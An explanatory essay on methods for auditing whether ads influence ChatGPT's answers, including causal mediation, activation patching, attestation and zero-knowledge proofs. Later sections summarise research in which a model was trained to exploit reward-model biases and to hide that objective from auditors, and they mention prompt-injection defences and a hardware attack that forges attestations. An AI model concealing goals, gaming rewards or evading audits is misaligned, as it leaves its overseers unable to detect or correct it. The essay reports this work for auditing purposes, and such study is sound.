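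*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) adapts equivalence testing to the MMD, so that a tester can disregard harmless differences such as rounding errors. Choosing the margin, the largest difference to treat as harmless, is hard because an MMD of 0.01 between two sets of texts has no obvious meaning for a user, unlike a two-point rise in mentions of a brand.

Nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of ChatGPT's model, but a tester could apply the same method to answers from accounts with and without ads. This might reveal a change that no one had thought to look for. The tester would still have to find out what the change was and whether any advertiser gained from it.

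### Effects and intentions

*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses two of these cases. Neither provides evidence of an order, although the title implies obedience. Nobody has found an instruction to write insecure code for Tibetans, and Grok 4's prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. By contrast, someone at xAI did write the instruction about misinformation in February. A user could not have told from the answers alone whether they resulted from a deliberate instruction or a tendency the model had learned in training.

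An accidental influence breaks some promises but not others, depending on their wording. "Ads do not influence the answers" is false if ads influence the answers at all, even by accident. Measuring the answers cannot by itself refute "We never intentionally degrade our models", because that promise is about intentions. Intent also affects the remedy, since an accidental influence may only need a bug fix, but a company that has sold favourable treatment may owe refunds or fines.

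The pattern of an effect can rule out some accidental causes. A faulty ranking program might favour shops whose names come early in the alphabet, whereas paid influence would favour shops that pay. If a tester buys ads for randomly chosen products and ChatGPT then mentions those products more often, alphabetical order can't be the reason. But a program that had learned from users' clicks to favour advertised products would produce the same result, even if nobody at the company had asked for it. To distinguish this from deliberate influence, an investigator would need the company's records or a search of the model itself for hidden goals acquired in training.

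## Causal mediation: finding the path an effect takes

If an ad changes an answer, whether the company has broken its promise can depend on how the ad influenced the model. Suppose two ChatGPT users ask for dinner ideas, and both answers recommend the same meal kit. One user had asked about an ad for the kit through "Ask ChatGPT", which OpenAI openly allows, and ChatGPT later drew on that conversation. For the other user, the ad system put the advertiser's text into the prompt, which would contradict OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT cannot see ads by default. A comparison of accounts with and without ads would count both recommendations as effects of advertising.

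Causal mediation analysis divides an effect into the parts that occur through different causal paths. A mediator is a variable on a path between the cause and the effect. Here, the mediators include ChatGPT's memory and the web pages it retrieves before answering.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

A simple model has three variables, each either 0 or 1. *X* is 1 if ads are on, *Z* is 1 if the search returns the brand's page, and *Y* is 1 if the answer names the brand. The ads can affect the answer through the page or directly, where "directly" covers every path that avoids the page. *Z*(*x*) is the value *Z* would take if *X* were set to *x*, and *Y*(*x*, *z*) is the value *Y* would take if *X* were set to *x* and *Z* to *z*.

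According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the three notions of direct effect in use today all appear in Robins's early papers. Robins and Sander Greenland analysed direct effects in nonlinear systems in 1992. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) added a definition of indirect effects that also works in such systems.

| Effect | Formula | What it compares |
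|---|---|---|
| Total | E[*Y*(1, *Z*(1))] − E[*Y*(0, *Z*(0))] | Ads on and ads off, with the search free to respond |
| Controlled direct | E[*Y*(1, *z*)] − E[*Y*(0, *z*)] | Ads on and ads off, with the page always present (*z* = 1) or always absent (*z* = 0) |
| Natural direct | E[*Y*(1, *Z*(0))] − E[*Y*(0, *Z*(0))] | Ads on and ads off, with the search results that each conversation would get without ads |
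| Natural indirect | E[*Y*(0, *Z*(1))] − E[*Y*(0, *Z*(0))] | Search results as they would be with ads and without, while ads stay off for everything else |

The controlled and natural direct effects can differ. Suppose the search returns a certain brand's page only when ads are on, and a hidden instruction tells the model to praise advertisers whose pages it has read. The natural direct effect is zero, because without ads the search doesn't return the page. The controlled direct effect with the page present is not zero, and a tester could find it by pasting the page into the chat. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because a tester can block the path through the page by holding the page fixed, but the direct path has no variable in the middle to hold fixed.

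### Two leaks that add up to zero

In an invented example, ads raise the chance that the search returns a brand's page from 20% to 50%. Reading the page makes the model 40 percentage points more likely to name the brand. When ads are on, the provider also adds an instruction to avoid naming advertisers because it worries about looking biased. This instruction lowers the chance of a mention by 12 percentage points.

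| | Mentions without the page | Mentions with the page | Search returns the page | Mentions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads off | 15% | 55% | 20% | 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 55 = 23% |
| Ads on | 3% | 43% | 50% | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 43 = 23% |

The total effect is zero, but the ads affect the mention rate in two ways that cancel out. If the ads changed only the search, the mention rate would be 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 55 = 35%, so the natural indirect effect is +12 points. If they changed only the instruction, the rate would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 43 = 11%, so the natural direct effect is −12 points.

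Some users see the brand only because the ads brought up its page, and others lose a mention they would otherwise have seen. A tester who records only brand mentions would find no overall difference, and an equivalence test with a two-point margin would usually pass. A larger sample would make the wrong conclusion look more secure.

The tester could still find both leaks, one by counting citations and the other by turning off web search. If the answers cite the page whenever the search returns it, citations rise from 20% to 50%, which takes about 36 answers per arm to detect. With web search off, only the instruction can affect mentions. They then fall from 15% to 3%, which takes about 85 answers per arm to detect.

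Two unrelated effects would rarely cancel exactly by chance. But a company could produce exact cancellation by monitoring how often answers name advertisers and adjusting the instruction until the gap disappeared. It might regard the instruction as a safeguard. Partial cancellation can happen without any adjustment, and it can make a large leak look small enough to fall within an equivalence margin.

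The balance is also easily upset. In Pearl's example, a birth-control pill may cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots too. The pill's total effect depends on how likely the women in a study are to become pregnant, while its direct effect is more stable. Similarly, the total effect of ads on a chatbot's answers depends on how often the questions lead to a web search. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, recorded search queries by ChatGPT for 18 of 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of 55 informational ones. In the invented example, ads would lower mentions by 12 points on any question that never triggers a search. A partial fix would also upset the balance. If the provider stopped ads from affecting retrieval but kept the instruction, mentions of the advertiser would drop to 11%.

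The two parts add up to the total only if the size of one effect does not depend on the other. Suppose instead that the instruction lowers mentions by 2 points when the page is absent and by 22 when it is present. The overall rate with ads is still 23%, and the natural indirect effect is still +12 points. The natural direct effect is now 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−22) = −6 points. The remaining −6 points come from the interaction between the instruction and the page. With ads on, reading the page adds only 20 points instead of 40, so the path through the page contributes 6 points instead of 12. Anyone who reports that a path "accounts for" a share of an effect therefore has to say whether the other paths were on or off.

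### The assumptions behind the split

Tossing a coin to decide which accounts have ads is enough to measure the total effect. Dividing it into parts takes further assumptions. If they hold, the tester can calculate both natural effects from frequencies in the data:

natural direct effect = Σ [E(*Y* | 1, *z*) − E(*Y* | 0, *z*)] · *P*(*z* | 0)

natural indirect effect = Σ E(*Y* | 0, *z*) · [*P*(*z* | 1) − *P*(*z* | 0)]

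The sums run over the values of *z*, here 0 and 1, and the first number after each bar is the value of *X*.

One assumption is that no unmeasured factor affects both the page and the mention. The coin toss doesn't guarantee this, because it assigns the ads, not the search results. A brand in the news may appear more often in both search results and answers, even if the model ignores its page.

Tannenbaum's data show how strong such an association can be. Tannenbaum, who works for Aiso, a seller of tools for tracking brands in AI answers, analysed 34,960 responses from GPT and Gemini to prompts that named no brand. For prompts that led to a citation of the brand's own site in some runs but not others, the brand was mentioned more often in the runs with the citation, by about 40 percentage points on GPT and 49 on Gemini. These comparisons excluded runs in which the model had searched for the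 brand by name.

Repeating the same prompt controls for common causes that stay the same across runs, such as how much the model learned about the brand in training, but not for ones that vary from run to run. A search that returns the brand's own page may also return three favorable reviews, and the model may mention the brand because of those reviews. Tannenbaum does not treat the 40 points as a causal effect. A tester who did would probably attribute too much of any change in mentions to the brand's own page.

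A second assumption is that the ads don't affect any common cause of the page and the mention. ChatGPT's memory can violate this assumption. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that remembered details can shape web search queries as well as answers. If a user asks about a meal-kit ad, the memory of that chat can influence both which pages ChatGPT finds next week and what it writes about them. To isolate the path through the pages, the tester would need ChatGPT to have that memory when it searches but not when it writes. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness, because it would have to take one value on one path and a different value on the other. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof that in most settings the natural effects can't be recovered when such a variable is present, even if it is measured. Turning memory off avoids the problem by removing the variable.

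The last assumption is that *Y*(1, *z*) (the answer with ads on and the search result set to *z*) is independent of *Z*(0) (the search result with ads off), once the measured background factors are taken into account. The formulas need this assumption because the natural direct effect depends on *Y*(1, *Z*(0)), the answer with ads on but with the search result that the same conversation would have had with ads off. Nobody can observe this combination, because no conversation can take place both with and without ads. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with the point that observing it would require testing the same individuals twice, and that two randomised groups are no substitute.

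This assumption can matter a lot. Suppose a tester in the invented example has randomised both the ads and the page, and knows every number in the table exactly. If the page always leads to a mention in the 20% of conversations that find it without ads, even with the instruction in force, the natural direct effect could be zero. If the page never leads to a mention in those conversations, the effect could be as low as −23 points. The formula gives −12, but the data fit anything from −23 to 0, and further randomising the ads and the page would not narrow the range.

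*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if someone can say how to carry out the intervention. A provider often can do this. OpenAI's engineers, for instance, could replace a single ads switch with two, one for the search component and one for the part that assembles the prompt, and run all four combinations. In the example, they would see mention rates of 23%, 35%, 11% and 23%, and would not have to guess what happens under conditions they can't observe.

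Outsiders cannot split the switch into separate parts, but they can measure controlled direct effects, which do not require the cross-world assumption. If a tester pastes the same page into every chat and the answers still differ between accounts with and without ads, the difference violates noninterference and refutes an independence claim without any theory of mediation.

### What an outsider can see and set

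ChatGPT's website sends the browser more data than it displays. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this data to record search queries, retrieved pages and citations. Between March and July 2026, they put the same 80 questions to two ChatGPT models, 20 times each. The queries were missing from 261 of the 1,600 runs with GPT-5.3 but from none with GPT-5.5. Neither model ever searched for the user's exact words, so a tester can't infer the query from the question.

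Two runs of the same question shared, on average, only about 30% of their combined retrieved pages and 40% of their combined websites. More than 40% of the pages retrieved for a question appeared in just one of its 20 runs. A 30% overlap in pages between an account with ads and one without is therefore not a sign of a leak. The tester has to compare the overlap between the arms with the overlap within each arm, and should count websites as well as exact pages.

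Citations are easier to collect but incomplete. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) sent 651 questions to a ChatGPT model through the API, and all 22,315 pages it cited had appeared in its search results, so a citation is good evidence of retrieval. A missing citation, however, is weak evidence that the model did not retrieve the page. In Jiang and colleagues' data, GPT-5.5 retrieved an average of 23 main pages per run and cited six or seven, even counting supporting pages that users may not see.

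Using citations as a stand-in for retrieval can make a direct effect appear where none exists. Suppose the invented system has no instruction about advertisers, so the ads work only through the page, and the system cites the page only half the time it retrieves it. Among answers without the citation, 19% name the brand with ads off and 28% with ads on. This nine-point gap arises because the system more often retrieves the page without citing it when ads are on, but a tester might mistake it for a direct effect of the ads.

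The API is no substitute for the website here either. Jiang and colleagues found that Google Search and OpenAI's API together returned only about a quarter of the pages that ChatGPT cited. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same shopping question to ChatGPT's website and its API moments apart, and the two had only 12% of their displayed domains in common.

| Mediator | What an outsider can see | What an outsider can set |
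|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Most of them, in the data sent to the browser | Whether search is on, where the product allows it |
| Retrieved pages | Many of them in the same data, and the citations | Pasted text; crawler access to the tester's own site |
| Memory | A partial list of sources below some answers | On or off; deletion of saved items |
| Model version | A name, if the product shows one | Sometimes, through the model menu or the plan |
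| System prompt and filters | Nothing reliable | Nothing |
| Activity inside the network | Nothing | Nothing |

Pasting a page is the simplest way to set a mediator, but it also changes the conversation. A model may give more weight to text a user supplies than to the eighth result of its own search, so the page's 40-point effect could be different when the user pastes it.

A tester who buys ads for a shop can avoid this problem by controlling access to the shop's website. The tester randomly chooses which products to advertise, as before, and separately chooses half of the product pages to block from OpenAI's search crawler. The crawler that checks ads keeps its access. If advertised products gain mentions only when the search crawler can read their pages, the effect probably runs through those pages. If they gain just as much when the crawler is blocked, the effect takes another route,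 possibly through other websites that mention the product.

A tester can turn memory off, but it is hard to see what memory contributes when it is on. OpenAI warns that the sources listed below an answer may not include every factor that shaped the answer, so an empty list is not evidence that memory played no part.

Some routes would leave no trace in the queries, pages or memory. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes selling influence inside the model itself. The method finds the units of the network, called neurons, that most strongly promote a particular brand name. While the model writes, the system multiplies the activity of those neurons by a set factor. Advertisers pay according to how many neurons they want to amplify, and the prompt stays the same. In the paper's experiments, amplifying more neurons made the brand more prominent in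 the answers. This is a research proposal, and there is no evidence that any company sells such a product. If one did, an outsider could detect the total effect on the answers, but holding the pages and memory fixed would show only that the effect took some other path.

### Mediators inside the network

Someone with access to a model's weights can treat parts of the network as mediators. Vig and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which examined how individual neurons and attention heads (components that move information between words) contribute to gender bias. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues identify earlier experiments that switched neurons on and off, but credit Vig and colleagues with popularising the causal method.

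The usual technique is activation patching. An activation is the output of one component for a given input. To study a sponsorship instruction, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt that contains the instruction and save all the activations.
2. Run it on a matching prompt with a neutral sentence in place of the instruction, and note the lower probability of the sponsor's name.
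3. Run the neutral prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the probability of the sponsor's name rises towards its level in the first run.

If one head's activation restores most of the sponsor's advantage, the head carries information about the sponsorship. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) used the technique on a task closer to web search, in which a model decides whether a document is relevant to a query. The researchers patched components at the positions of the document, the query and the instruction to see which ones restored the model's "yes" answer.

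A researcher can also do the reverse, starting with the sponsored prompt and replacing one activation with its neutral version. The two procedures can give very different results. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this gap is the same kind of interaction that made the retrieval path's effect 12 points with ads off and 6 with ads on. The interaction arises because, in a standard language model, a running total carries information around every component to later layers.

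The demonstration used GPT-2, a small older model, and sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model predicts who receives the object, and its performance is measured by the gap between its scores for the right and wrong names. Inserting one attention head's normal activation into a run with misleading names widened the gap by 2.575. Removing the same activation from a normal run narrowed it by only 0.294, because an interaction of −2.281 almost cancelled the head's own effect. The head that ranked first of 144 by the insertion test ranked twelfth by the removal test.

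Testing groups of components can mislead in the same way. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads that earlier research had linked to the task narrowed the gap by about 4.8. Replacing all 144 narrowed it by only 3.68, because the other heads help when those 26 are working and push towards the wrong name when they are not. An auditor who removed a commercial model's heads one at a time could therefore conclude that none of them promotes a sponsor, even if several promote the same one.

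The interaction is small when the two prompts are very similar, so Vig and colleagues, who changed a single pronoun, could reasonably assume there was none. A sponsorship instruction several sentences long is a bigger change, so the researcher should run the test in both directions and report both results.

Patching can also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the normal states of two neurons lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first number from a run in state (1, 0) with the second from a run in state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.4 from zero and therefore outside the circle. The paper reports such departures with three common methods. Some are harmless, but others can activate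 pathways that play no part in normal operation and still produce the output the researcher expected. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to reduce this risk by patching only groups of directions that are nearly independent of one another.

Large models have too many components to test each one exactly, so researchers often use attribution patching, a faster approximation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) diagnoses the errors in this approximation and proposes a correction. Even exact results depend on the choice of prompts, components and outcome measure. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) therefore treats a positive result as evidence that a component contributes under the setup tested, not as a full explanation of the model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends that auditors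 try several sets of prompts and check that the method finds nothing in a model with random weights.

Patching also needs two runs that differ, so swapping activations between runs with ads on and off will not reveal a preference trained into the weights, which both runs share. To find it, the researcher would have to compare the model with an earlier version, or compare prompts about different brands.

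### Allowed and forbidden paths

Courts had to decide which causal paths are acceptable in discrimination cases long before chatbots carried ads. Pearl quotes a 1996 US court ruling in which the test is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". An employer may hire fewer women because fewer female applicants have a required qualification, but may not reject a qualified applicant for being a woman. In this example, the law forbids the direct path from sex to hiring but tolerates the path through qualifications.

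Researchers later turned this idea into requirements for algorithms. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if a protected attribute, such as sex or race, had been different. It also includes a version that applies only to certain paths. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) considers a case where the attribute's direct effect and its effect through one mediator are unfair, but its effect through another is acceptable. The algorithm must remove the unfair influence and keep the rest. *SPARC* (2024) argues that requiring a total effect of zero can be too strict, because an attribute may legitimately influence the outcome. This requirement can also be too weak, as the example of the two leaks shows.

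*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a general recipe. Choose the forbidden paths, change the attribute along those paths only, and leave it at its original value everywhere else. The decision is fair in this sense if it stays the same. For ChatGPT, let *M*(*x*) be the memory of any chats in which the user asked about an ad, and let the retrieved pages *Z* depend on both the ads and that memory. A promise that allows only the "Ask ChatGPT" path requires

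*Y*(1, *Z*(1, *M*(0)), *M*(0)) and *Y*(0, *Z*(0, *M*(0)), *M*(0))

to have the same distribution. In both expressions, the memory is what it would be without ads, so only the forbidden paths can make a difference.

Effects along chosen paths are usually even harder to estimate than natural direct effects, but here the tester can block the allowed path. If the test accounts never use "Ask ChatGPT", no such memory exists, and an ordinary comparison of accounts with and without ads measures the combined effect of all the forbidden paths. Effects along different forbidden paths could still cancel one another, so the tester should record citations and other outcomes besides brand mentions.

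Deciding which paths to forbid is harder. Suppose a shop has always blocked OpenAI's search crawler. When the shop starts buying ads, it unblocks the crawler, as OpenAI recommends, and ChatGPT then begins to recommend the shop's products. The decision to advertise has changed the answers, through a step that any website can take for free. This is probably acceptable if the promise is read narrowly, to mean that no advertiser can buy favour, but it is a leak on the broadest reading, that having an ad business changes nothing. OpenAI's published promise does not list the permitted paths, so two testers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the company had kept its word.

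## Evidence from inside the company

OpenAI's engineers can see the parts of ChatGPT that outside testers have to infer. *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, published in OpenAI's *Engineering* section on 21 October 2026, describes how the company's ads fit around those parts. This description does not prove that the system works that way, but it is easier to check than a bare promise because an auditor with access can compare it with the code.

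### From conversation to ad

EconoTimes describes how the system selects an ad:

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to look up possible ads.
2. A language model trained for this task interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks assess each candidate's eligibility, relevance and engagement, while filters apply targeting and policy rules, manage budgets and remove duplicates.
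4. An auction tool, not the language model, decides the placement and the price.
5. A last check drops ads that are inappropriate or arrive too late.
6. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the reply.

The services, models and code that handle ads are separate from those that generate answers, so a slow or broken ad system does not delay a reply. If so, the model can write its answer without receiving anything from the ad system. But it could still use ad data when that data is available, or use a copy stored earlier. OpenAI's engineers could check this by switching off the ad services for randomly chosen conversations and comparing the answers with those from other conversations. Outsiders could make a rough version of the same comparison during an accidental outage, although whatever broke the ads may also have broken other things.

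The two systems do share data. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* says that the ad system uses the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, context from the user's other ChatGPT activity. Noninterference allows the ad system to read this data, but an auditor would need to know whether the ad services can also write to the memory, the search index or the prompt.

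The auditor would have to repeat the check as the product changes. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad chat with an agent sponsored by a business. Such an agent's replies can openly serve the sponsor. But if ChatGPT's memory keeps anything from that conversation, the sponsor could affect ordinary answers later, as with "Ask ChatGPT". According to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, advertisers can also now bid through software from two outside companies, Magnite and PubMatic, which gives the protected inputs another way into the system.

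### Ads and answers in one data stream

An analysis of captured ChatGPT traffic in April 2026 found that ad units arrived in the same data stream as the answer. This is compatible with OpenAI's account of separate systems, because the stream is only the last stage of delivery. Two services can produce the ad and the answer separately, then pass them to a third that sends both to the user over one connection, without the ad affecting the answer.

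Sending the ad and the answer in separate streams would not be evidence that the answer is independent of advertising either, because a provider could use an advertiser's bid to write the answer and still send the ad over another connection. Captured traffic shows only what left the servers, and any influence would have happened before that.

If the ad auction takes place after the model has finished writing, its result cannot have affected the text. But advertisers set their bids and budgets before the conversation starts, so a system could favour a high bidder before any auction. Outsiders also cannot tell when the auction took place, because they see only when the ad arrives.

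### What separate systems leave open

Separating the ad services from the answer system mainly blocks influence through the prompt. It does not cover the decisions and data that other routes of influence depend on.

| Route | Does separation at run time block it? | Records an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Yes for text from the ad system, but not for other commercial instructions | Complete prompts, with the source of each part |
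| Choice of retrieved pages | Only if the search component uses no ad data | The ranking code and a list of its inputs |
| Memory and earlier turns | No, if the user asks about an ad | A log of what created each memory |
| Training on engagement or revenue | No | The training data and the scores that training rewarded |
| Choice between model versions | No | Launch reviews and the figures that managers saw |

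Training is the hardest of these to rule out. OpenAI (2026) wrote in March that its ads were becoming more relevant "as we learn from feedback", which is ordinary practice for an ad system. But if a different team used clicks on those ads as a sign of satisfaction when training the chat model, the model could learn to write answers that lead to clicks, even if the two systems shared no code when answering users. Axios reported that Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising work, told reporters in May that ads "do not influence the core organic model". Taken literally, this claim covers training too, but it also needs evidence.

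A commercial objective can also be part of the answer system without involving ads. Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, let users buy products inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a fee. OpenAI said it did not prefer these products in its results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI disclosed this, and a buyer may well prefer an easy checkout. Even so, completely separating the ad system from the answers would not have removed this ranking factor.

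### Labelling data and blocking its path

Information-flow control enforces a rule such as noninterference while a system runs. Every piece of data carries a label, and anything the system computes from it inherits the label. If a meal-kit company's bid is labeled "commercial", a page's ranking score that depends partly on the bid is also labeled "commercial". The component that assembles the prompt then rejects any data with that label.

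The system also has to track influence that doesn't copy any data. Under the rule "if the bid is above $3, search the shop's website", the search query contains nothing from the bid, but anyone who sees that the search happened can infer that the bid was above $3. A careful system therefore labels everything that happens because of such a condition "commercial".

Once labelled text enters a language model, every later word may depend on it, so a cautious system has to label the whole reply. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that avoids this problem while protecting AI agents from malicious instructions in emails and web pages. One model writes a short program based on the user's request, without access to the untrusted material. Another model reads that material but cannot take actions. A separate interpreter runs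 the program, records the source of each value and blocks forbidden uses.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of AI agents with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. OpenAI could use a simpler method to keep ads out of the prompt, checking the labels before the text reaches the model, with much less overhead.

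The labels are the weak point. Bids from an outside company's software need the same label as bids from OpenAI's own, and one missing label can let commercial data reach an answer. The model's weights are a bigger problem. If training used ad clicks, the weights and every answer they produce should strictly be labeled "commercial", and the system would have to block every answer. To keep ChatGPT running, someone would have to declare the weights free of commercial influence, which is the point in dispute.

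### Showing which program ran

An auditor who approves code also has to know that the company's servers run it. Hardware attestation is a way to check this. When a server starts, its processor computes a hash of the software (a short string that changes if the software changes at all) and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved code.

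Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, a system it announced in 2024 for running AI requests from its devices. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect and lists each version in a public log. A device sends its request only after verifying that the server runs a listed version. If OpenAI did the same, researchers could look for code that passes ad data to the answer system, and users' browsers could reject servers running uninspected software.

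Attestation takes little enough computing power for everyday use. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips reduced the amount of text they could process by 4–8%. The loss shrank when inputs were longer and when the chips handled more requests at once. The main burden is likely to be the inspection, because a company that updates its chatbot every few days needs someone to review each version.

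A matching hash shows which program ran, but not whether its data were neutral. The approved program might query an outside database for the best pages about running shoes, and the database might rank sponsors' pages higher. The approved weights might also have a commercial bias that no one can see by reading the code.

*TEE.fail* (2025) describes a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD machines and forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server. That requirement protects a company that rents machines in someone else's data centre from most outsiders, but a provider that wanted to deceive its auditors may have the servers in its own building.

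### Proving how an answer was computed

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it and without relying on special hardware. Let *W* be the model's weights, *s* the hidden part of the prompt, *u* the user's message and *y* the answer. The provider first publishes a commitment to *W* and another to *s*. A commitment is a short string that reveals nothing about the data but fits only those data, so the provider can't change them afterwards. With each answer, the provider then proves that it knows a *W* and an *s* that fit the commitments and for which

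*y* = *f*(*W*, *s*, *u*),

where *f* is the model's calculation. If the model picks words at random, the proof has to cover the random numbers too.

Most of the calculation consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. An old trick shows how someone can check a product without repeating all the work. Suppose *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *X* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a company claims that their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The checker picks two random numbers, say *r* = (2, 3), and multiplies in stages:

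- *X* times *r* is (28, 38), and *W* times that is (104, 236).
- The claimed product times *r* is (104, 239).

The results differ, so the claim is false. The last entry should have been 50. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, this check takes about 3*n*² multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes *n*³. If the checker draws each random number from a very large set, a false claim almost never passes. Proof systems for language models use more complex random checks that also keep *W* secret.

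The company still has to produce the proof, which is too slow to do for every reply from a large chatbot. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove a calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was under 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cut the time for GPT-2 to under 25 seconds, but GPT-2 is a 2019 model about a hundred times smaller than the one in *zkLLM*.

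An auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. The provider would commit to each answer when sending it, and learn only later which ones it must prove. If the provider had used different weights for 1% of the answers, the chance that 300 checks would miss all of them would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At 15 minutes each, the 300 proofs would take about three days on one machine.

Such proofs could show that Free and Plus users get the same weights, or that a provider fixed its weights in March and left them unchanged, so no campaign sold in April can have affected them. But if training had already taught the model to favour advertisers, the company could run it faithfully and every proof would pass. The hidden part of the prompt could also contain sponsored text, unless the provider proved that it had built the prompt without using ad data.

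Proofs of training would cover an earlier stage, showing which data and rewards produced the weights. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, reported that proving a single training step took 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters. Large language models are far bigger and take many steps to train, so such proofs are far from practical for them. Someone would also have to judge whether the data and rewards were commercially neutral, which cryptography cannot establish.

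### Searching a model for a hidden objective

If the concern is training, auditors can search the finished model for what it has learned. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an exercise at Anthropic in which the researchers knew what the model had learned but the auditors did not.

The researchers gave a model the objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate replies during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases, and it then exploited others that appeared only in the documents. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the objective when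 asked.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them could examine its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's activity into patterns that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not identify the objective.

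This is evidence that internal access helps, although the sample included only one team without it. The task was also easier than a search for commercial bias might be, because the training data contained documents describing the biases. A model that learned to favour purchases through thousands of small rewards may have no such documents in its training data, and auditors might find only slightly higher scores for replies that end with something to buy.

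Anthropic has since tried to automate these audits. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that audited the same model. The agent could question the model and inspect its internal activity, but had no access to its training data. It found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

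A clean report from such an audit would therefore be weak evidence that a model has no hidden commercial objective. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has one. If the audit finds such objectives 42% of the time when they exist, and never reports one that doesn't exist, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 6% (0.1 × 0.58 / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9)).

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help an AI agent that had to choose when to use them and interpret the results. Agents did best with tools that used another model to generate many varied prompts. The hidden behaviour was harder to find in models that had learned it from example conversations than in those that had learned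 it from documents. This is discouraging for audits of commercial bias, because a chatbot would probably learn such a bias from example replies and their scores.

### How revenue targets reached Google's search team

The second objective may act through the people who decide what to build, in which case an auditor might find nothing in the code or weights. Emails from 2019, made public in the antitrust case United States v. Google, show how this can happen.

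In February 2019, Google's search revenue was falling behind its targets, and the company declared a "code yellow", its term for an urgent problem. Staff responsible for search had to help find ways to increase queries, since more queries mean more chances to show ads. Ben Gomes, who ran search, objected that it was "getting too close to the money". He also pointed out that Google could easily increase queries by making search worse, for example by turning off spelling correction, because people would have to search again.

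That May, the advertising executive Jerry Dischler wrote to colleagues about the quarter's revenue target. The search team was speeding up a new mobile layout that would bring in more money, but Dischler said it would not be enough and asked for more queries from Google's web browser, Chrome. This matters even if the ad auction was not connected to the ranking program, because people with a revenue target took that objective to people who could change the product.

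The writer Ed Zitron argued in *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024) that this pressure had damaged the search results, and suggested that a ranking update in March 2019 was part of it. Google called that baseless speculation, said it had designed the update to improve quality, and repeated that its ads systems do not affect organic results. The emails don't refute this, because they show the pressure and Gomes's resistance to it but not a ranking change made for revenue. However, Google's statement about its ads systems could be true even if managers had chosen a worse product to sell more ads.

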